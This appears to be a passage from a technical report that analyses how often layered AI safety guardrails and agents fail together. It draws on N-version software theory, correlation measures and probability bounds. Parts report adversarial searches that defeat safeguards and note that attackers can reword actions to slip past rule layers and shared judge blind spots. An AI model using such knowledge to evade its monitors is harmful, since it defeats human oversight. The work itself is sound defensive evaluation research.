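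Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the general theory for a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whatever output the majority of the programs produce. For each input x, Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x) as the share of programmers, out of some large population, whose program would fail on that input. If two programs come from randomly chosen programmers, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

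probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product baseline. A variance is never negative, so the average joint failure rate is never below the baseline. The two are equal only if essentially every input is equally difficult. In the example above, the variance is 0.0729, which is the difference between the average joint failure rate of 0.0829 and the baseline of 0.01.

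Eckhardt and Lee considered constant difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned against treating rare failure as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies. Even mild variation raises the chance of joint failure. If two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

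To show how large the error from assuming independence could be, they used a hypothetical distribution of difficulty in which an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the hypothetical distribution, it would take 17 programs to do as well. They had no data from which to estimate a realistic distribution, so the 17 is only an example. Their result is also an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may have no failures in common.

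Eckhardt and Lee's model has a single θ because every programmer comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the versions to come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties of an input for the two methods, the formula becomes:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ₁)(mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

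Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains why one would require teams to use different programming languages, testing and analysis techniques: an input that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. Two versions can then fail together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches the same conclusion for hardware, where the chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

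To adapt the earlier example, suppose that the 10% of items that are hard for layer 1 are easy for layer 2, and a different 10% are hard for layer 2 and easy for layer 1. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Both layers miss 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.91% of the items in each hard group and 0.01% of the rest, so the joint miss rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the product baseline.

A stack of several language-model judges resembles Eckhardt and Lee's case. In Yang's tests, pairs of judges missed far more items together than multiplying their miss rates would predict. Hand-written rules combined with a judge are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, and in Yang's tests the number of items missed by both the rule-based layer and a judge was close to the prediction.

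### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Teams had built redundant software for aircraft and railways before anyone had designed an experiment to test whether its versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports one that Knight and Leveson ran in 1984. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other, that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs (a co-run test) and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

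Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

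The overall figure doesn't show how much the pairs of versions differed. One pair failed together 15 times, compared with about 11 expected under independence. In another pair, one version failed on 71 inputs and the other on 427, including all 71 of those. This pair is at the worst-case bound, since running both versions would correct none of the better version's failures. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would most likely have had none in common.

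Some of the coincidences came from shared mistakes. Two programmers overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and the other on 37, all of which were among the 231. But a shared mistake did not always make versions fail on the same inputs. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. The error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times. An engineer who knows that two layers have the same weakness still doesn't know how often they miss the same item.

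Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they tested only one application, that the programs were short, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that redundancy may provide less reliability than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Their experiment is good evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. But we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect for guardrails, which differ from these programs in almost every respect, including how often they fail.

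### Measures that use the product as a reference

Several measures express how far a joint miss rate is from the product baseline. In the running example, layers 1 and 3 have miss rates of 10% and 20%, so their product baseline is 0.02. Suppose a co-run test finds a joint miss rate of 0.05.

The excess, 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, is the share of harmful items that get through beyond what independence predicts. The observed-to-product ratio is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. This ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, which is 5 for this pair. For two layers that each miss 1%, the limit is 100, so the same ratio can mean strong dependence in one pair and weak dependence in another.

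Solving the identity for φ gives 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. The largest possible φ comes from setting J equal to the smaller miss rate. If p₁ is the smaller:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁)))

φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For this pair φ_max is 0.67, so the observed φ is 37.5% of its maximum.

Yang introduces a measure called the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n_mult. It answers the question of how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had a miss rate of g, the geometric mean of the actual miss rates. Since n such layers would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ:

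n_mult = ln J / ln g

Here g is √(0.10 × 0.20) = 0.141 and n_mult is 1.53, so the two layers are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Two independent layers have an n_mult of 2, and a pair that misses together less often than independent layers would has a higher value. Replacing J with the smallest miss rate gives the lowest possible value, or floor. The floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ, and for this pair it is 1.18. If a test finds no joint misses, n_mult has no point estimate, only a lower limit that depends on the number of cases tested.

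For the same two layers, the measures change with the joint miss rate as follows:

| Joint miss rate | Excess | Observed-to-product ratio | φ | φ/φ_max | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independence) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.53 |
| 0.10 (worst case) | 0.08 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.18 |

Unequal miss rates make φ misleading for comparing pairs of layers. In the bottom row, layer 3 misses everything that layer 1 misses and adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.67. Two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 7% also have a φ of 0.67, although the second layer stops 30% of what gets past the first. If their joint miss rate were 7.5%, φ would rise to 0.72, and they would appear more strongly coupled than the bottom-row pair even though the second layer would still add protection. In Knight and Leveson's worst-case pair, with 71 and 427 failures, φ is only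 0.41.

Bhardwaj and colleagues observed such a reversal in their experiments, where two conditions changed order depending on the measure because the agents failed at different rates. They classify φ as sensitive to the separate failure rates and the logarithm of the odds ratio as insensitive to them. The odds ratio is the odds that layer 2 misses an item that layer 1 missed, divided by the odds that layer 2 misses an item that layer 1 caught. It is 1 when the layers miss independently and infinite when one layer's misses lie entirely within the other's, however unequal the miss rates are.

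Very unequal miss rates also make n_mult hard to interpret. One layer Yang tested, a list of 50 forbidden patterns, missed 85.7% of the actions it should have blocked. When Yang paired it with a judge, the floor was between 1.83 and 1.88. Almost any result would have looked close to independence, so Yang drew no conclusions about independence from these pairs. Yang therefore reports the floor next to every n_mult value, along with a rescaled value that is 0 at the floor and 1 under independence.

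None of these measures shows how safe a stack is. For example, two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful items have an n_mult of 2 but let through 25% of those items, while two layers that both miss the same 1% have an n_mult of 1 and let through only 1%.

### A reference point but not a safety margin

The product baseline is useful because every measure in the table needs a point of comparison. It is also a null hypothesis that a co-run test can reject, as Knight and Leveson's did. But failing to reject independence doesn't establish it, particularly when joint misses are rare.

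Yang tried to establish independence for the four pairs that combined the rule-based layer with a judge by showing that each pair's odds ratio was between one half and two. None passed. Three had too few joint misses to pass even if their observed odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be within 0.30 of zero, but so did a pair of judges whose misses clearly tended to coincide. Yang concluded that the looser test could not establish independence and reported only that no dependence had been detected.

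Allowing a margin for error above the baseline may not be enough, because a few items that every layer misses can raise the joint miss rate well above it. Suppose the operator of the three-layer example can accept a joint miss rate of 0.5%, about twice the baseline of 0.24%. If one harmful item in 100 is in a language that none of the layers understands, and the misses on all other items are independent, the joint miss rate is 1.2%. Testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer's own miss rate is the same as before.

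Srivastava's evaluation procedure requires the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval for any two controls unless someone has shown that they are independent. For controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time, this means planning for a joint failure rate of up to 10%, where multiplication would give 2%. Applying a safety factor to the product doesn't avoid the problem, because the size of the factor still has to be justified. To cover every coupling, it would have to be 5 for these two controls, about 42 for the three-layer stack, and a billion for ten layers that each miss 10%. Multiplying the product by these factors just gives the miss rate of the best single layer.

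## Where measured stacks fall between the bounds

In Yang's tests on 560 harmful agent actions, a rule-based layer missed 13.4% and a language-model judge missed 10.5%, while 1.3% got past both. A second judge also missed 10.5%, and 5.2% got past both judges. The two pairs have the same Fréchet-Hoeffding interval, [0, 10.5%]. The two judges let through four times as many harmful actions as the rule-based layer and first judge did, even though their product baseline is slightly lower, at 1.1% compared with 1.4%.

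Three studies from 2026 measured how often AI components fail together. Yang tested guardrails on a fixed set of actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them against an adversary that adapts to each guardrail. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead studied AI agents carrying out tasks, and the same bounds apply to how often two agents fail together.

### One rule layer and four judges

Yang's rule layer has 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands. The four judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All five layers judged every action. An answer of "review" counts as a catch in the opening figures but as a miss in the table below. All figures are counts out of 560 actions, and the intervals and baselines are calculated from each layer's misses.

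| Pair | Fréchet-Hoeffding interval | Product baseline | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 0 to 55 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Rules and Haiku | 0 to 76 | 10.6 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 0 to 61 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 0 to 78 | 14.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0 to 55 | 6.0 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0 to 55 | 7.5 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 0 to 55 | 10.5 | 32 |
| Haiku and Opus | 0 to 61 | 8.3 | 35 |
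| Haiku and Sonnet | 0 to 76 | 14.5 | 52 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 0 to 61 | 11.7 | 53 |

For every pair that includes the rule layer, the joint failure rate is near the product baseline, at 11% to 18% of the worst case. Their φ values run from −0.03 to 0.05, and none differs significantly from zero. For the pairs of judges, the joint failure rate is 49% to 87% of the worst case, with φ between 0.33 and 0.60, and all six correlations are significant. Sonnet missed 53 of the 61 actions that Opus missed, so adding Sonnet to Opus would stop only eight more.

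Measured in multiplication-equivalent layers (n_mult), the rule layer and a judge are together worth 1.86 to 2.09 independent layers, while two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The pairs with GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the all-Claude pairs, but Yang had no record of the exact GPT-5.5 version or its settings. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, had complete records for two of the three sets of actions. Paired with each of the other judges, it scored 1.26 to 1.34, much like a pair of Claude models.

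Larger stacks depart further from the product baseline. All four judges missed the same 19 of the 560 actions, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicts about 0.16 joint misses. Adding the rule layer reduced the 19 to two, but multiplication predicts only 0.02 for the five layers. Two joint misses are compatible with a true rate between 0.04% and 1.3%, and even the bottom of that range is about ten times the product baseline of 0.004%. The rule layer's near-zero correlation with each judge therefore doesn't justify multiplying all five rates.

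### How firm the near-zero correlations are

The rule layer and Opus had 7 joint misses in 560, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. For the two judges in the opening comparison, the range is 3.5% to 7.3%. The data therefore show that the two kinds of pair differ, but the rule layer and a judge could still miss together anywhere from about a third as often to nearly twice as often as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. This is why the formal test of independence failed for all four pairs.

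Mixing different kinds of action also makes the rule layer look more independent of the judges. Yang drew the actions from three sets. In the set covering cloud services and similar infrastructure, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions because its patterns weren't written for that field, while three of the four judges missed a smaller share than they did overall. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same set, the odds ratio between the rule layer's misses and a judge's rose for every judge, from 0.7–2.2 to 1.7–4.0. With so few joint misses, none of these ratios is distinguishable from 1, but all four are above it, in the direction of positive dependence.

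The rule layer's miss rate of about 6% on the other two sets may also be misleadingly low. Its developers tuned it on one set and added rules after seeing failures on the other. All three sets come from the project that produced the rule layer.

The judges' miss rates depended heavily on the version tested. The Sonnet version in the main experiment missed 95 of the 560 actions when reviews counted as catches, while an earlier version missed 21. Substituting the earlier version lowers the worst case for the rule layer and Sonnet from 13.4% to 3.8%. The earlier version also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the later one. Coupling patterns hardly changed when Yang reran all three Claude judges with fixed versions. Pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and pairs with the rule layer between 1.88 and 2.18. In these tests, changing the version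 moved the bounds much more than a pair's position between them.

Two layers can be nearly independent in their misses but dependent in their false alarms. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge had a φ of only 0.06 for misses. Each blocked 17 of 246 harmless actions, and six of these were the same, compared with about one expected under independence. Together they blocked 28, between the bounds of 17 and 34. All six shared false alarms were on commands that resembled data theft or network probing. Six cases are too few to say much about this judge.

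### Counting a request for review

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" 47 times, far more often than any other layer. Counting those answers as catches reduces its misses from 55 to 8. The worst-case bound for any stack that includes it then falls from 9.8% to 1.4%, although the judge's behaviour is the same.

The scoring rule also changes how independent GPT-5.5 seems. With reviews counted as catches, its φ with the other judges is between 0.15 and 0.25, lower than for any other pair of judges. But each of the other judges also missed five or six of the eight cases GPT-5.5 still missed, which puts the pairs at 63% to 75% of their worst case. The correlation is low mainly because GPT-5.5's miss rate is much lower than theirs.

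The choice of whether to count reviews as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them always favored the judge that deferred most often. One of the five concerned the value of adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges. GPT-5.5 seemed to stop 21 actions that all three missed, but for eight of those it only requested a review. A deployer can count all 21 if its reviewers respond in time, but only 13 if they don't.

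### A better rule layer that stopped nothing more

Yang also tried adding a pack of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. To measure the effect in a stack, Yang took each of the four possible combinations of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed and the rule layer caught. The total across the four combinations was 86 with or without the extra rules, and the actions were the same.

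On the cloud set, the extra rules caught 15 more harmful actions, but all four judges had already caught every one of them, so joint misses didn't fall in any stack. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates would have predicted a fifth fewer joint misses in each stack. The worst-case bound predicted this better in the pairs with GPT-5.5 and Opus, because the judge has the lower miss rate in those pairs and the bound doesn't change when the rule layer improves.

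By the same count, adding the fourth judge to a combination of three stopped 22 actions in total, about a quarter of what the original rule layer stopped. Even the list of 50 forbidden patterns, which catches little by itself, added nine. A layer's own miss rate was therefore a poor guide to what it contributed. This result comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, and Yang warns against concluding that better rules always duplicate what judges catch.

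### A test set that defeats most layers

The lower bound has been zero for every pair so far because the layers catch most harmful items. Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on another research team's collection of risky code snippets. Every layer missed more than half of the 558 snippets that all four layers judged. The rule layer missed 431, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407.

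The rule layer caught 127 snippets and the best judge caught 222. Even if they never caught the same one, together they would stop only 349, so at least 209 would get past both. The joint miss rate for this pair is therefore between 37.5% and 60.2%, with a product baseline of 46.5%. For the rule layer and the weakest judge, the interval is 50.2% to 72.9% and the baseline is 56.3%. Testing each layer separately would have been enough to show that neither pair protects well against these snippets.

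The lower bound for all four layers together is also zero. It would be positive only if the misses totaled more than 1,674 (three times 558), and they would total 1,652 even if every judge missed 407 snippets.

On Yang's rescaled measure, where 0 is the worst case and 1 is independence, the pairs with the rule layer scored 0.43 to 0.49. These scores correspond to joint miss rates of about 53% or 54% for the pair with the best judge and 64% or 65% for the pair with the weakest. The rule layer still did better than a second judge, since pairs of judges scored only 0.11 to 0.19. But it was much less independent than on the original actions, where pairs with the rule layer scored 0.86 to 1.10.

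When reviews count as catches, Yang attributes 76% to 91% of the rule pairs' excess joint misses to some snippets being harder for every layer. Yang had to leave out 40 snippets because a platform filter blocked every response from Haiku on them, and these omissions may not be random.

### Safeguards tested on different prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. One was a guard model, a language model trained to classify harmful text. Two were filters based on statistics of the wording, and two were probes that read the chat model's internal activations. The other two were a system prompt that encouraged refusals and a method that compared the model's responses to several altered copies of a prompt. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran a separate automated search against each safeguard for a wording that would defeat it.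 The results show which requests could get past each safeguard.

The 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 on Vicuna. Correlations of this size can occur even when safeguards share no weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the search three times with no safeguard present, the sets of requests that succeeded in different runs had an average correlation of 0.620.

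Five pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026. None of the five was distinguishable from 0.620, because the three estimates averaged to get that number ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. When a human annotator's labels replaced the automated ones for the responses the annotator had checked, the average fell to 0.594 and no pair was above it.

Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easy to get past the bare model and others were hard, whatever safeguard was added. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation.

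One can't place these correlations in the interval for a stack, because the safeguards didn't judge the same prompts. For example, the search succeeded on 72% of requests against one of the wording filters and 74% against the other. Treating these as miss rates on the same items gives a lower bound of 46%. But if each filter blocked every prompt written to defeat the other, no prompt would get past both, and the true joint miss rate on those prompts would be zero. The 46% is a valid lower bound on the share of requests for which the adversary could defeat both filters using a separate prompt for each, but not on how often a single prompt defeats both.

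Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one test with shared prompts. They gave all 800 final prompts from one round of searches to every safeguard and counted a miss when the user received a harmful answer. On Vicuna, one filter and one probe missed exactly the same prompts because neither blocked any of the 800, not because they shared a subtle blind spot. Each missed 73.5%, so their joint miss rate was also 73.5%, the top of its interval, [47%, 73.5%].

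The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and had a miss rate of 1.4%. The inactive filter missed every prompt that the guard model missed, so this pair was also at its worst case. φ was only 0.07, but that is the highest value possible for miss rates so far apart. The filter adds nothing to the guard model on these prompts, but anyone who took the low φ as a sign of independence would expect it to stop about a quarter of the guard model's misses.

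On Llama-2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. A high block rate can therefore overstate a layer's contribution when many of the test's attempts would have failed without it. This shared test covers only one round of searches, so there is no repeat run for judging its uncertainty.

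### Two agents that share a model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of AI agents on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Fixed code, with no language model involved, checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always ran Mistral Small. The second ran Mistral Small on 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same vendor on another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor on the rest.

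| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Product baseline | Both fail | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Other model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% |
| Other model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% |

The best case is zero in every row, and all three pairs are close to the worst case. When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of these. The correlation was 0.916.

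Replacing the second agent's model weakened the association. The odds ratio, which doesn't depend on how often each agent fails, fell from about 780 with the same model to about 130 with another model from the same vendor and 107 with one from a different vendor. The drop from 780 to 130 is statistically significant, but the difference between 130 and 107 is not, and which of those two pairs is more strongly coupled depends on the measure of association. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the vendor would reduce the dependence further, but they report that it did not.

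A weaker association didn't always mean fewer joint failures. The smaller model from the same vendor failed on half of its tasks, so pairing it with the better model led to a slightly higher joint failure rate (38.2%) than pairing two copies of the better model (36.3%). The joint failure rate is therefore more useful than the association for choosing a second component.

Part of the dependence may arise because the second agent worked from the first one's output, so a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's output. Agents with the same model still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and changing one of the models again reduced the dependence. One of these experiments also included a pair whose models stayed fixed while another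 agent's model was varied, and that pair's dependence did not change. Shifts in the tasks or the service during the campaign are therefore unlikely to explain the effect of changing the model.

The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more or less capable one, since the substitutes differed in both respects. It is also only indirect evidence about guardrails, because its agents failed on more than a third of ordinary tasks, whereas a guardrail has a narrower job and, if it works well, a much lower failure rate. The closest parallel is a stack with two judges that run the same model under different instructions. The results suggest that the second judge would add little, but they don't provide an estimate of how much.

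### Agreement between the studies and the limits of small counts

Yang found that language models fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, as did Bhardwaj and colleagues. Neither study found a reliable benefit from using a second vendor, but the evidence about vendors is thin because Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute of each kind in their main experiment. Conventional machine-learning classifiers can also have dependent errors. In a study by McDonnell and colleagues, which Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, a system of three such classifiers had a joint error rate 3.5 times what independence predicts.

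Shared difficulty explains much of the excess joint misses in both guardrail studies, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses on the main set of actions to difficulty, depending on which other layers are used to measure difficulty and how reviews are counted. Neither study could determine whether the rest comes from flaws the layers share.

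The two guardrail studies tested different things, so they conflict less than they seem to about whether mixing different kinds of layer helps. Yang used actions fixed in advance and found that rules and judges came close to independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed examined which requests an adversary can get past each safeguard when free to change the wording, and they could not distinguish any pair of safeguards, however different in design, from repeated runs against no safeguard. As Yang notes, someone familiar with the rule layer's patterns could phrase a harmful action to avoid them all. The rule layer's miss rate on such actions would be close to 100%, so the joint miss rate would be close to the judge's own. The low joint miss rates for rules and judges are therefore good evidence about actions like those in the test, but weak evidence about a determined attacker.

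The stacks that work best are the hardest to estimate precisely, because they leave few joint misses to count. On one of Yang's three sets, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rule layer and any judge, but that result is consistent with a true joint miss rate of up to 2.8%. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran another pair in which the first agent was much more capable than the second and failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent also failed on all 33, which puts the pair at its worst case, but in another such pair the first agent failed only once.

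Repeated runs can be misleading in the same way. After two runs on Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a reference correlation of 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm their result on Vicuna. After the third run, the reference fell to 0.304 and eight pairs exceeded it. The adversary had succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changes between runs could change the correlation substantially.

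Testing more items would directly reduce the uncertainty. If Yang's rule layer and Opus had judged 5,600 harmful actions instead of 560 and jointly missed the same 1.3%, the range of plausible joint miss rates would be about 1.0% to 1.6% instead of 0.5% to 2.6%.

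## Narrowing the interval with extra data or assumptions

Narrowing the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval requires data or an assumption about how the layers' misses overlap. This information may raise the lower bound, reduce the upper bound, or both. To show that a stack is safer than its best layer, an operator needs to reduce the upper bound.

### Miss rates for separate groups of items

Suppose half of all harmful items are requests in plain English and half are requests hidden in computer code. Layer 1 misses 2% of the English requests and 18% of the hidden ones. Layer 2 misses 20% of the English requests and 4% of the hidden ones. Overall, the two layers miss 10% and 12%, as in the running example. Based on these overall rates alone, the joint miss rate could be as high as 10%.

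The bounds also apply within each group, and averaging them gives bounds for the whole population:

| Harmful items | Layer 1 misses | Layer 2 misses | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (half) | 2% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden in code (half) | 18% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 10% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

Out of 100 harmful requests, layer 1 misses one English request and nine hidden ones, while layer 2 misses ten English requests and two hidden ones. At most one English request and two hidden ones can get past both layers, so the upper bound on joint failure falls from 10% to 3%. Vendors only have to report miss rates for the same groups to get this reduction, without running the layers together.

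Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* that averaging the bounds over groups never widens the interval. They study how a person's outcome with a treatment relates to their outcome without it, but the same mathematics applies to two layers. They also state that the interval stays the same only if the rates are constant across groups. This condition is too strict because the upper bound also stays the same whenever one layer is best in every group.

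For example, suppose that 10% of harmful items use a disguise that works well against both layers. Layer 1 misses 70% of the disguised items and layer 2 misses 80%. If they miss about 3.3% and 4.4% of the rest, their overall miss rates are still 10% and 12%. Layer 1 misses a smaller share of both groups, so the upper bound remains 10%. But at least half of the disguised items must get past both layers, which raises the lower bound from zero to 5%. The product baseline of 1.2% is below this bound, so the analyst can rule out independence without running the layers together.

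Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, found a similar pattern when one AI agent worked on a task and a second continued in the same workspace. Both agents broke the rules in four times as many runs as they would if their violations were independent. The agents' separate logs, combined with each task's risk class, bounded the joint violation rate between 3.1% and 11.5%. The risk classes raised the lower bound but left the upper bound at 11.5%, the second agent's overall violation rate.

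Yang's results suggest that groups could help more when a stack combines different kinds of layer. The rule-based layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in the cloud set, but only about 29 of the other 473. A judge that missed 59 of all 560 actions, but a smaller share of the cloud set than of the full set, would miss at most nine cloud actions. The groups would then lower the upper bound on the number of actions missed by both layers from 59 to about 38 (9 + 29).

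The result depends on how common each group is in deployment. If attackers in the first example switch entirely to hidden requests, the upper bound rises from 3% to 4%, the highest any mixture can reach while the rates within the groups stay the same.

An untested group can widen the interval more. Zhao and colleagues show that separate tests leave a component's failure rate uncertain by up to the share of situations the tests never covered. If neither layer of a stack has been tested on a group that makes up 5% of harmful items, the whole group might get through. The upper bound in the first example would then rise from 3% to almost 8%.

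Very small groups cause a different problem by making the estimated upper bound too low. Suppose both layers miss 10% of the items in every group, so grouping should not change the bound. If each vendor tests only five items per group, at least one layer will record no misses in most groups by chance. The smaller of the two measured rates will then average about 3.5% across groups, although the true upper bound is 10%.

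Sun and Zhang address a related problem: when the two rates are nearly equal in many groups, an analyst can't tell which is smaller. One of their solutions replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation that makes the statistics easier. The approximation is always slightly below the true minimum, so a safety bound based on it would have to add the difference back.

### Joint miss rates for pairs of layers

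An operator may know how often each pair of layers misses the same item without having run the whole stack. For example, a vendor might have compared its filter with two competing filters in separate tests, and a customer might have compared those two with each other.

Suppose that, in the three-layer example, layers 1 and 2 both miss 3% of harmful items, layers 1 and 3 both miss 5%, and layers 2 and 3 both miss 4%. Any item that gets past all three layers also gets past layers 1 and 2, so the joint miss rate can't exceed 3%. The lower bound is still zero. On 100 harmful items, the two extremes are:

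| Layers that miss the item | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 3 |
| Layers 1 and 2 only | 3 | 0 |
| Layers 1 and 3 only | 5 | 2 |
| Layers 2 and 3 only | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 1 only | 2 | 5 |
| Layer 2 only | 5 | 8 |
| Layer 3 only | 11 | 14 |
| None | 70 | 67 |

Both columns have the same miss rate for every layer and every pair, so the interval is [0%, 3%]. Pair rates reduce the upper bound from 10% to 3%, but they don't determine whether the true rate is near the product baseline of 0.24% or more than ten times as high.

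The lower bound rises above zero when two pair rates add up to more than the miss rate of the layer they share. Suppose the pair rates are 7% for layers 1 and 2, 8% for layers 1 and 3, and 6% for layers 2 and 3. Layer 1 misses 10 items in 100. Layer 2 also misses seven of those ten, and layer 3 misses eight, so at least five get past all three layers. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest pair rate, so it is between 5% and 6%, and the pair rates almost determine it.

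Each of Yang's four judges missed at least 55 actions, and each pair shared at least 27 misses. Knowing the pair rates would have cut the upper bound on misses shared by all four from 55 to 27, and the true figure was 19. Adding the rule-based layer reduces the smallest pair count to seven, and two actions got past all five layers. The product baseline is well below one action in both cases. The pair bound is much closer than the baseline to the true figure for the four judges, but the baseline is closer for all five layers, though still too low.

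All the pair rates must describe the same population of harmful items. Rates from different test sets may contradict each other. For example, if 10% of items get past layer 1, 9% get past both layers 1 and 2, and 9% get past both layers 1 and 3, then at least 8% must get past both layers 2 and 3. If only 1% got past both layers 2 and 3 in a separate test, then the tests used different kinds of items, sampling error was large, or one of the layers had changed.

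### A linear program over all miss patterns

With four or more layers, finding every restriction by hand becomes hard. A computer can find them by treating the share of items with each miss pattern as an unknown. Three layers have the eight patterns shown in the table above, and k layers have 2ᵏ.

Let x(T) be the share of harmful items missed by exactly the layers in the set T. The unknowns must meet three conditions:

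- Every x(T) is zero or more.
- All the x(T) add up to 1.
- If m(S) is the known rate at which all the layers in a set S miss together, then the x(T) for all the sets T that contain S add up to m(S).

The program maximises and minimises x(T), with T containing every layer, to find the upper and lower bounds on the joint miss rate. Every condition is a linear equation or inequality, so standard software finds the exact answer. If the only data are the layers' individual miss rates, the program gives the Fréchet-Hoeffding interval. For a voting stack, the analyst instead maximises the total share of items missed by enough layers to get through.

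Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the bounds are sharp for whatever joint rates the analyst supplies, and that adding a joint rate never widens the interval, because a new condition can only eliminate couplings. But the number of unknowns doubles with every layer. Their programs with up to four components ran in milliseconds, but they describe a chain of 50 components as too large to solve.

Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, uses a similar program for numerical inputs. The method divides each input's range into slices, and every combination of slices becomes a cell. The analyst can assign probabilities to the cells by assuming independence, by choosing a copula, or by searching over every assignment that preserves what is known about each input separately. The same method could apply to guardrails that return scores.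 It also allows for inputs whose own distributions are known only roughly, so it doesn't require exact miss rates.

### From measured rates to a certificate

The program treats the joint rates as exact, but a test gives only estimates. In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published a certificate that allows for sampling error. It gives a lower bound on how often a chain of AI agents all succeed, and they construct it as follows:

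1. Choose which rates to measure, such as how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. They call these rates moments.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each moment. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, divide the 5% equally among the moments and then between the two ends of each interval.
3. Search over every joint distribution whose moments all lie within their intervals, and report the smallest rate of all-agent success.

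With at least 95% probability, every interval contains the true value of its moment. When that happens, the search includes the true distribution, so the smallest result can't exceed the true success rate. This holds however the agents' failures depend on each other.

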